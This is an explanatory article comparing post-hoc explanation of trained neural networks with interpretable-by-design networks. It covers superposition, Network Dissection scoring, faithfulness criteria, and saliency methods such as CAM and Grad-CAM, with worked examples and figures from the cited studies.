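# Explaining a trained neural network or training an interpretable one: what each approach gains and costs

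## The choice and the four criteria

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights using examples, but it produces no explanation of what they do. Interpretability is the search for ways to find out why a network gave a certain answer. A basic choice in the field is whether to train a network as usual and explain it afterwards, or to train a different kind of network whose parts people can read from the start.

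Even when a network is highly accurate, we still need to know how it reaches its answers. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018), a survey of the early work, describes a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted another mouth over it, the lipstick score hardly changed, because the network was relying on other features of the face, such as the eyes. Where eye make-up and lipstick usually occur together, such a network can do well on test photographs while relying on the wrong features.

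### What an image classifier computes

Much of the early research concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN used as a classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of pixel values and puts out one score for each class it knows: cat, dog, sheep and so on. Between input and output lie layers. Each convolutional layer holds a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of weights, often three positions by three, that slides across the grid coming from the layer below. At every position (i, j) the network computes

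activation(i, j) = max(0, b + sum of each weight × the value beneath it),

where b is a constant that training also sets. The grid of these activations is the filter's feature map. A large value in the upper left of the map means that the filter's pattern occurs in the upper left of the image. The last layers combine all the feature maps into class scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

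Kwon (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, summarises a pattern in which early layers respond to points and edges, middle layers to contours and textures, and late layers to objects and scenes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced an example of this build-up in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons detects cars using window detectors for the top of its field of view and wheel detectors for the bottom.

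Filters learn these patterns during training, which adjusts every weight to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the class scores are from the correct labels. An ordinary loss has no term that rewards a filter for responding to only one part of an object. So a single filter in a high layer may respond to both a cat's head and its legs, the motivating example in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017). This does not harm recognition, since both parts are evidence of a cat, but a person who sees a high activation cannot tell which part caused it.

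### Units with several meanings

A neuron or filter that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues reported a well-known example in InceptionV1, a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such units make a network hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can study separately.

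Why would a network mix things up like this? In one layer of InceptionV1 Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars and little else. In the next layer the network had spread its car signal over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They named the phenomenon superposition: the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, by using overlapping directions. (A direction is a fixed combination of neurons, say 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another.)

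A small example shows why this can work. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The overlap (dot product) between any two directions is then −0.5. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and setting negative values to zero removes the error entirely. When two features are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as the features seldom occur together, which is roughly true of dogs and cars. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a toy network had to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

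Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as the research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two features may be at right angles to each other but not line up with the neurons, so each neuron responds to both. A rotation can separate these features, but it cannot separate features in superposition, because they outnumber the neurons.

Language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, raise the same difficulty. Nguyen, McLean and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues describe neurons that activate in several contexts with distinct meanings, and suggest superposition as one possible cause.

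Researchers now dispute how common the problem is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence. Cammarata blames the muddle in InceptionV1's late layers on architectural faults and weak tools. With newer architectural features, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Engineers made those changes to help deep layers learn, so interpretability improved as a side effect of work on performance. For language models, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early model. In 2023, with older tools, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its neurons.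 In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a separate reason for going back to neurons. They found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Mixed units are probably rarer in current networks than most researchers believed a few years ago. The head-and-legs filter comes from work on networks of InceptionV1's generation, and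 modern filters may not all look like that.

### Three approaches

A post-hoc explanation is computed from a trained network without changing it, so the network's accuracy is unaffected. The explanation might be an artificial image that activates a given filter as strongly as possible, or a map of the regions in a photograph that did most to raise the score of the class the network chose. However, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, write that post-hoc methods do not easily capture how a trained network really processes its inputs, and that they often require a lot of computation.

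One can instead make a network interpretable by design, choosing its structure or loss before training so that people can understand its parts. Ji and colleagues sort such networks into five families by the form their explanations take: contributions from input features, transparent functions, named concepts, comparisons with learned example cases, or logical rules. The interpretable CNN of Zhang, Wu and Zhu adds a loss that pushes each filter in a high layer to respond to a single object part. Such constraints may reduce accuracy, and they don't help someone who must explain a network already in use and cannot retrain it.

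Hybrid methods start from a trained network and either attach an interpretable network to it or convert it into one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, attach an "explainer" network to a trained classifier, the "performer". The explainer is trained to rewrite the performer's mixed feature maps as maps of object parts. Sparse autoencoders are also attached to trained networks, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies them to the early layers of InceptionV1, an old classifier. Conversion changes the network people will use, so its accuracy has to be measured again.

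The distinction between designing an interpretable network and converting a trained one is not sharp. Zhang, Wu and Zhu set out to design interpretable CNNs, but they loaded most of the convolutional layers from a network already trained on 1.2 million images and then fine-tuned the whole network, which in practice is close to conversion.

### The comparison table

Zhang, Yang and Wu (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, an extended abstract of the explainer paper, set three lines of research against four criteria:

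| | Disentangles interpretable signals | Gives semantic explanations | Puts few restrictions on structures and losses | Does not affect discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN visualisation | blank | blank | tick | tick |
| Interpretable networks | tick | tick | blank | blank |
| The explainer network | tick | tick | tick | tick |

Disentangling means separating signals that a network mixes. For the cat filter, this would mean one map for the head and another for the legs. A further goal is to separate what people can interpret from what they cannot, so that an analyst could say, for example, that 90% of a layer's information concerns object parts and the other 10% textures and noise. A visualisation of the mixed filter shows the signals together, so the viewer has to separate them.

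A semantic explanation uses concepts that people can name. A heat map over a photograph of a bird marks a bright patch near the top, while a semantic explanation identifies that patch as the head and gives its share in the decision. In one of the 2018 explainers, Zhang and colleagues assigned 58 filters to a bird's head, 167 to its neck and 243 to its torso.

The column on restrictions shows which networks a method can be applied to. Anyone can visualise the filters of a CNN that somebody else trained for another purpose. An interpretable CNN needs a special loss during training, and capsule networks, another interpretable design, need a special structure, but most existing CNNs have neither.

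Discriminability is how well a network distinguishes classes, which researchers usually measure as accuracy on images not used in training. The explainer gets a tick because it sits beside the performer without changing it. An interpretable network gets a blank because its constraint may lower accuracy. In the 2017 experiments, VGG-S's accuracy at distinguishing one kind of animal from everything else fell from 97.74% to 95.47% with the constraint.

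### Where the table falls short

That fall is only part of the result. On the same dataset, when VGG-S had to tell six animals apart with a standard loss, the interpretable version did better, at 86.13% against 78.15%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training made the later learning easier. One blank cell thus covers a loss of two points and a gain of eight. The ticks hide just as much. The 2018 explainer drew about 96% of its signal from object-part filters when the performer was VGG-16, a larger network, and 58% when it was the older AlexNet, on the same bird photographs. (Even these percentages need care, since they are a weight that the explainer's own training loss pushes upwards.)

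Zhang and colleagues warn that the table summarises only the mainstream of each research direction. One exception is the explanatory graph, covered in Zhang and Zhu's survey, which sorts the patterns inside each filter of a trained CNN into separate nodes, one for each part, without changing the network. The table has no row for this post-hoc method of disentangling patterns.

The table also comes from the explainer's inventors. The explainer has the only full row, and two of the columns are the issues that the abstract names as its focus. Some of the ticks look generous. "Few restrictions" should mean that the method works on most networks, yet the 2018 experiments left out residual and dense networks, whose skip connections combine features from different layers in one feature map and make it harder to read. The tick for discriminability is correct for the performer, but when Zhang and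 colleagues classified images using the features that the explainer had rebuilt, errors rose from 5.95% to 6.97% for VGG-S and from 2.03% to 2.17% for VGG-16. The explainer loses some of the information that the performer uses, so it explains slightly different features from the ones that give the performer its accuracy.

The table omits one criterion, which is whether the explanation is true of the network. This is usually called faithfulness, and the way to test it is to use the explanation to predict what will happen when something changes. Olah and colleagues make the standard falsifiable by saying that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

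An explanation can satisfy the table and still fail here. "Cat faces and car fronts" is a semantic description of the InceptionV1 neuron, and people used it for years. Cammarata now describes the neuron as detecting pointed things. According to Hindustan Times, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The old description gives no reason to expect the pool tables. The new description may also be incomplete, and Nanda worries that a neuron whose meaning seems plain may do something else in combination with others.

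The faithfulness criterion applies to every row. Zhang and Zhu note that when a network turns feature maps back into images, the picture is not guaranteed to match what the CNN represents. Interpretable networks have an advantage because people read the same filters that the network uses to classify. But the loss in the 2017 paper only pushes each filter towards some consistent part of the animal. It doesn't name the part, and a person who looks at the activations and labels the filter "head" can be wrong.

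## Measuring the criteria before choosing

A tick in the comparison table shows that a method does something, but not how well. Most of the columns have a usable score, but every score depends on choices that can favor one method over another, so it is better to make those choices before training anything.

### Matching units to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proposed a score for disentangling that later work has borrowed. Its dataset combines several image collections and has labels for 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. The score measures how well a unit's strongest activations match the region of a single concept.

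The procedure starts by running every image through the network and recording the unit's feature maps. Next comes a threshold, set so that only 0.5% of all positions exceed it. Each map is then enlarged to the size of its image, and the area above the threshold is the unit's region M. For a concept with labelled region L,

IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both),

with both counts summed over the images. IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 when the regions coincide and 0 when they never touch. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, the unit takes the one with the highest value. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, which Bau and colleagues call unique detectors. Thirty dog units therefore count once.

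A cutoff of 0.04 is lax, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their area. It is low partly because M covers only 0.5% of positions. If grass covered 5% of the images' area, a unit that fired only on grass could score no more than about 0.1. Bau and colleagues' project page shows units from a large network with scores between about 0.09 and 0.29. Moving the cutoff changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter test for object parts, requiring an IoU above 0.2 in a single image. They score a filter by the share of images in which it passes for the part it matches best.

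The score's inventors point out that a unit will score as uninterpretable if the labels don't include what it detects, even if its meaning is clear. If Cammarata is right that the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed things, it would score poorly unless someone had labelled pointed things.

The count also depends on the size of the layer. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of one network's last convolutional layer and simplified the layers above it, many more unique detectors appeared, and accuracy fell by half a point. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues found the most unique detectors in ResNet but the most per unit in VGG. A fair comparison keeps the width fixed or reports both the total and the number per unit.

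### The rotation experiment

Earlier work had suggested that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. Bau and colleagues tested this on an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They replaced each of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer with a random mixture of all 256, using a rotation (a change of axes that preserves lengths and angles).

Suppose one unit responds to heads and another to legs. Rotating them by 45 degrees produces one unit equal to 0.71 × head + 0.71 × legs and another equal to 0.71 × legs − 0.71 × head. Both new units mix the two parts, but no information is lost, because adding and subtracting them gives back the originals.

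In AlexNet the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations did less damage, and the number fell steadily as the rotation grew.

The rotation did not change the network's discriminative power. The original network computes g(f(x)), where f is everything up to the chosen layer and g is everything after it. With a rotation Q and its reverse Qᵀ, the new network computes g(QᵀQf(x)). The two rotations cancel, so the output is identical for every image. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from a rotated layer. They took an AlexNet that classified 365 kinds of scene with 50.3% accuracy, froze its lower layers and retrained the top. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it.

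Two networks can give the same answer to every image even though one has five times as many readable concepts as the other. Accuracy can't distinguish them, so interpretability has to be measured separately. Mixing the concepts also brings no benefit here. Rotating the representation back would restore the detectors without changing the network's answers, though features in superposition can't be recovered so easily.

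Ordinary training can also make a network more accurate but less interpretable. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate the axes of its internal representation during training.

Later work limits where the rotation result holds. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace it to ReLU, the step that sets each unit's negative activations to zero. They prove that the only invertible linear changes that have the same effect whether applied before or after ReLU are reordering the units and rescaling them by positive amounts, so the units' own axes are special. In a standard ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable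 units, as in 2017. The number did not drop in a ResNet-50 without ReLU at the measured point, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there.

Both of those networks had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. If a layer has no activation function, its units are just one arbitrary choice of axes among many, so a low count is weak evidence that the layer lacks interpretable structure. It therefore helps to check for an activation function before counting interpretable units.

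### Location instability

Zhang and colleagues also use a score that needs only landmarks, which are single points such as the centre of an animal's head. If a filter always detects the shoulder, its peak activation should stay at about the same distance from the head in every photograph. For each image,

d = (distance from the filter's peak to the landmark) / (length of the image's diagonal),

and the filter's location instability is the standard deviation of d over the images. For each landmark, Zhang and colleagues use the 100 images that activate the filter most strongly. They then average over landmarks and over all the filters in the layer. Lower is better.

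In an invented example with four images, filter A has distances of 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20. The mean is 0.20 and the squared deviations average 0.0002, so the instability, which is the square root of that average, is about 0.014. Filter B has distances of 0.05, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. Its mean is also 0.20, but its squared deviations average 0.01875 and its instability is about 0.137. On an image 224 pixels square, the spread is about 4 pixels for A and 43 for B. The ordinary networks in these experiments had an average instability of around 0.14, close to filter B's.

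The score does not account for direction. A peak 50 pixels to the left of the head in one photograph and 50 pixels to the right in the next counts as perfectly stable, although using several landmarks makes this error less likely. The score is also based on only the highest peak in each image, so a filter that fires on a cat's legs as well as its head will pass as a head filter if the highest peak is always on the head. Location instability therefore works best alongside an overlap score such as IoU, which includes all the strong activations.

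### Names that people accept and can use

A filter's activation can stay in one place without anyone knowing what the filter detects. Naming what it detects is easier than checking the name. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They tested only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 91% of the descriptions that people had written and 71% of the automatic labels. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. Some disagreements are hard to settle. For example, human annotators described one unit as a "windows" detector, while its automatic label was "chequered".

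In a yes-or-no vote, people may approve any plausible phrase. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, guarded against this when they checked a library of 33,732 concepts that a language model had named. Annotators first saw only the words typical of a concept's texts and wrote their own name for the concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses.

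Annotators then scored candidate names from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other annotators 3.50. Names borrowed from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less, and these decoys provide the baseline needed to interpret the 3.98. The scoring round covered only 34 concepts, and it compared names with words from annotated text. It did not test whether a network's internal variables carry the same meanings, which Madsen and colleagues rely on a language model to judge.

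A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the network will do. The experimenter hides the network's answer, shows the explanation and asks people to guess the answer. HIVE, a 2022 user study of image classifiers, similarly tested people's judgement of predictions. A prediction test needs a control group that sees only the input. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, people who name the object in the photograph will predict its answer about 90% of the time without an explanation. The test set should therefore include plenty of the network's mistakes.

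### Listing the restrictions

No formula captures how restrictive a method is. A short list does better, with entries for retraining, labels, permitted layers and extra computation.

Retraining is often unavoidable because the constraint is part of the network's mathematics. Ji and colleagues tabulate such constraints for networks that weight their input features. Some designs require nonnegative weights that add up to 1, while others use exactly K features. In one early design, each weight must roughly equal the rate at which the output changes with that feature.

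A comparison should list the labels needed for training separately from those needed for scoring. Zhang and colleagues train interpretable filters without labels for object parts, but they needed datasets with marked landmarks to test whether the filters worked. At the other extreme, Madsen and colleagues trained a model to label more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text with concepts.

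The entry for layers records which parts of the network the method changes and which architectures it has worked on. Zhang and colleagues, for example, modified only the top of each network. Extra computation is best reported as a share of the total, at the model size people will use. The concept-handling part of Madsen and colleagues' design makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million but about 4% in one of 8 billion, so a small pilot would greatly overstate the extra computation needed at full size.

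### Comparing accuracy in pairs

The drop in discriminability is the gap between the constrained network and a paired baseline, which is the same network trained on the same data without the constraint. The two should also share their starting weights and training schedule.

Pairs of models that differ only in whether they are interpretable are less common than they might seem. Zhang and colleagues started their ordinary and interpretable networks from the same pretrained layers, but added an extra convolutional layer to the interpretable ones. That layer may account for some of the difference in accuracy, whichever kind did better. Madsen and colleagues do train exact pairs of small models, with and without the concept-handling part, using the same data and optimiser. But when they compare their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, with other developers' models, the data and computation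 also differ, so we can't attribute the gap to interpretability alone.

One run of each network is not enough, because accuracy varies with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Godfrey and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.3 ± 0.2% for small networks that differed only in their seeds. If AlexNet varies as much, the gap between 51.9% and 51.7% after retraining is noise. Interpretability should also be measured across several seeds. In the 2017 experiments, three new runs of AlexNet produced similar numbers of detectors, but other methods may vary more. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that networks of equal accuracy can give contradictory explanations of the same input.

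The result should appear in two forms:

cost in points = baseline accuracy − constrained accuracy

error ratio = (100 − constrained accuracy) / (100 − baseline accuracy)

The constraint lowered VGG-S's accuracy by 2.27 points on the task of distinguishing one kind of animal from everything else, which doubled its error rate from 2.26% to 4.53%. On the same task, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, which multiplied its error rate by 3.4. A 2.27-point loss from a baseline accuracy of 60% would multiply the error rate by only 1.06.

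The difference in percentage points alone understates the loss when the baseline is already very accurate, while the ratio of error rates alone can make a trivial loss look large. A rise in errors from 0.1% to 0.2% is also a doubling. A ratio below 1 means the interpretable network made fewer errors, as on the six-animal task, where the ratio for the interpretable VGG-S is 0.63.

Language models have no single error rate, so the usual comparison is prediction loss at equal computation, together with benchmark scores.

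### Five conditions for faithfulness

The table leaves out one criterion, which is the hardest to score. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, which sells interpretable models, set out five conditions. The first three concern cause and effect inside the network, and the last two concern meaning.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | Check that the network computes its output from the variables named in the explanation. |
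| Agreement | Use the explanation to predict the effect of a change, then make the change and compare. |
| Validity | Check that training prepared the network for changes of that kind. |
| Interpretation | Have people name the variable from the evidence, without seeing its label. |
| Coverage | Work out what share of the output the explained variables supply, and report the rest. |

Agreement has a formula. Let the output be the score that the network gives to a possible next word. The condition holds if

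|actual change in score − predicted change in score| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. Suppose, to invent a case, that an explanation credits the concept "sports" with 1.8 of the score for the word "goal". If removing the concept lowers the score by 1.7, the error is 0.1, and the explanation passes at a tolerance of 0.2.

Validity matters because a network may behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data. In the lipstick example, masking the mouth would provide only weak evidence on its own, since a face with a blank patch is a strange input. Pasting in another mouth is a better test because the result still looks like a face.

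Some errors violate the interpretation condition but pass the causal tests. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The label is misleading even though removing the variable changes the output by exactly the predicted amount. Researchers call this leakage, and it is a particular problem for networks that route their predictions through named concepts.

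Coverage stops a method from passing on a technicality. Steerling-8B splits each output score into a part from named concepts, a part from unnamed concepts that the model found for itself, and a residual. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up, even if the concepts are useless. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual would make the split exact but empty. They measure

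coverage = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|),

and report 0.876 for Steerling-8B. This counts the unnamed concepts as explained, though nobody has said what they mean. With invented contributions of 1 from named concepts, 7 from unnamed ones and 2 from the residual, coverage would be 0.8 while people could read only a tenth of the score. A buyer should ask for the named share separately.

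The conditions are sensible, but they also suit what the company sells. Nativeness rules out most explanations from a second network, and validity favours models trained with the test in mind. Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee the conditions, which is weaker than claiming they always fail them. Olah and colleagues propose predicting the effect of editing a weight, and an analyst who does this can pass the agreement test on an ordinary network.

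The fairest way to use the list is to make the same changes to every candidate and compare the errors. In a design like Steerling-8B's, the explanation matches the model exactly by construction, but only for the last step, from concepts to output scores. The design does not explain how the network gets from the text to the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that it does.

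## Explaining a trained network without changing it

A post-hoc explanation of an image classifier is usually either an artificial image that activates one unit or a heat map. A heat map, also called a saliency map, assigns each pixel or region a number for how much it contributes to a class score.

### Images that excite a unit

Feature visualisation starts from random noise. The analyst runs the noise image through the network and computes the gradient of the chosen unit's activation, which is the rate at which the activation would rise as each pixel gets brighter. A small step in that direction gives an image that excites the unit slightly more, and the process repeats many times:

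new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation.

The final image may show fur, wheels or eyes. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, trace the method to 2009 and note that later researchers added constraints to make the pictures more appealing. Part of what a viewer sees therefore comes from the constraints rather than the network.

Such a picture describes the unit's general behavior. To find out why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat, the analyst needs a heat map.

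### Gradients of the class score

The simplest heat map shows the gradient of the class score S with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the cat score by 0.03, that pixel's gradient is 3. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel.

A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Take a toy network whose score equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this. The analyst chooses a baseline input, usually a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

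attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the line.

In the toy network, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole drop. Over a full image, the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. The choice of baseline matters because a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of 0, even if the network recognises the object by its black parts.

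Other variants mainly change how the map looks. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, which gives crisp outlines of things like stripes and pointed ears.

### Occlusion

Occlusion tests which parts of a photograph affect the network's class score. The analyst covers a patch, runs the network again and records how far the score falls, then moves the patch and repeats. If the cat score drops from 8 to 5 with the head covered and from 8 to 7.5 with the tail covered, the head mattered more. Because the method uses only the network's outputs, it needs no gradients and works on a model that somebody else runs behind a website.

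The map depends on the size of the patch. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The map can also miss a cause when the network has redundant evidence. If a network can recognise a cat by either ear, covering one ear doesn't change the output, so neither ear shows up on the map. The method is slow, because moving the patch 8 pixels at a time across an image 224 pixels square takes 784 runs of the network. Covering a patch also makes the image unnatural, so the validity condition from the previous section applies here.

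### Class activation maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it for networks with a simple ending. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to one number, and a single linear layer turns those numbers into class scores. Leaving out a constant factor, the score of one class is

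S = Σₖ wₖ × (sum of fₖ(x, y) over all positions),

where fₖ(x, y) is the activation of filter k at position (x, y) and wₖ is the weight from that filter to the class. The order of addition makes no difference, so the analyst can add up the filters first, one position at a time:

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y).

The grid M is the class activation map. Its entries add up to the class score, so CAM accounts exactly for the last step of the computation. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph is less exact, because each grid position depends on a wide region of the photograph.

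Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, which mix all the positions together and leave no single weight for each filter. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to rebuild them. They replaced the top layers with a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, pooling and a linear layer, then fine-tuned the result on 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Their figures can be compared in the two forms set out earlier. Error is the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong.

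| Network | Error as built | Error after rebuilding | Cost in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% | 2.2 | 1.07 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 3.1 | 1.10 |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 8.5 | 1.20 |
| AlexNet, two more layers added | 42.6% | 44.9% | 2.3 | 1.05 |

These pairs differ in more than the pooling. Adding two convolutional layers recovered most of AlexNet's lost accuracy, which suggests that much of the loss came from the missing layers. GoogLeNet (the same network as InceptionV1) already ended in average pooling, so it could produce a map without being rebuilt. Zhou and colleagues removed its upper layers to get a map of 14 × 14 positions instead of 7 × 7. This lowered its classification accuracy by 3.1 points, but when they drew a box around the brightest region and checked whether it enclosed the right object, the error fell from 60.1% to 56.4%.

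### Grad-CAM and the hidden negative evidence

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues designed as a generalisation of CAM, makes a map for almost any convolutional network without rebuilding it. It replaces the linear weight wₖ with an averaged gradient:

αₖ = average of ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y) over all positions

L(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x, y)).

Here S is the class score before the network turns its scores into probabilities. In a network that already ends the way CAM requires, the gradient of S is the same at every position and proportional to wₖ, so the CAM and Grad-CAM maps agree up to a constant factor, apart from the max(0, ...) step. In other networks the gradient may vary by position. Grad-CAM discards that variation by averaging, so it is an approximation there, whereas CAM is exact for the networks it applies to.

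The approximation does not reduce the network's accuracy. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, the original VGG-16 had an error of 30.38% and the version rebuilt for CAM had 33.40%. This gap is three points, compared with 2.2 in Zhou and colleagues' figures, because the two groups used different baseline errors for the original network. Boxes drawn from the two kinds of map were about equally good. Grad-CAM's error was slightly lower when only the network's top-ranked class counted (56.5% against 57.2%) and slightly higher when any of the top five could count (46.4% against 45.1%).

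The max(0, ...) step, called rectification, removes negative values from the map. Suppose the last layer has two filters with maps of 2 × 2 positions. One has a 4 in the top left and zeros elsewhere, with a weight of 0.5. The other has an 8 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, with a weight of −0.25. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 = 2 in the top left and −0.25 × 8 = −2 in the bottom right. CAM keeps both numbers. They add up to a class score of 0, which means there is no net evidence for the class. Grad-CAM sets the −2 to 0 and shows a single bright spot in the top left. It would show the same picture if the second filter had output only zeros and the score had been 2.

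Selvaraju and colleagues rectify the map because they want the regions that support a class, and negative regions probably belong to other objects. Leaving out rectification raised the error of their bounding boxes from 59.7% to 75.0%. Rectifying therefore makes sense for drawing a box around a cat, but the case for it is weaker when the aim is to explain a score that depends on evidence both for and against the class. The analyst can recover the evidence against it by reversing the sign of the gradients, which in the example would highlight the bottom right.

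A bright, clear Grad-CAM map for a class is also no evidence that the network considered that class likely. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so subtly that a person would not notice, yet the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM still located the dog and the cat when asked for those classes, which they count as robustness. But the network had given "boxer", the dog's class, a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰.

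Heat maps can still lead to useful discoveries. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 search-engine images of each, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which gave the team a reason to count the men and women in the training images. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. The same count would have revealed this bias without the heat maps. After the team added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%.

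One test of faithfulness compared several maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images, using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that two maps ranked all the regions in the same order of importance. Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and CAM 0.208. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation to sharpen it, reached 0.261. Even the highest of these correlations is modest, and the occlusion maps used as the reference have faults of their own.

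### Comparing maps with those of a randomised network

A heat map may look convincing because it outlines the object, whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting from the top layer and working down, and checks whether the map changes. The researchers did this in 17 stages to Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a fresh network on them. Such a network can memorise its training set, and theirs got more than 95% of it right, but it does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

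Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed as the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM had scored best in the comparison with occlusion, so a method can do well on one measure of faithfulness and fail another. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, makes the same point about guided backpropagation, which does well on other common metrics.

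The result also casts doubt on an earlier user study. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown 54 people explanations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only photos that both networks classified correctly. People rated VGG-16 as more reliable even when they saw only guided backpropagation images. If those images barely depend on what a network has learned, the raters may have been responding to differences between the two architectures.

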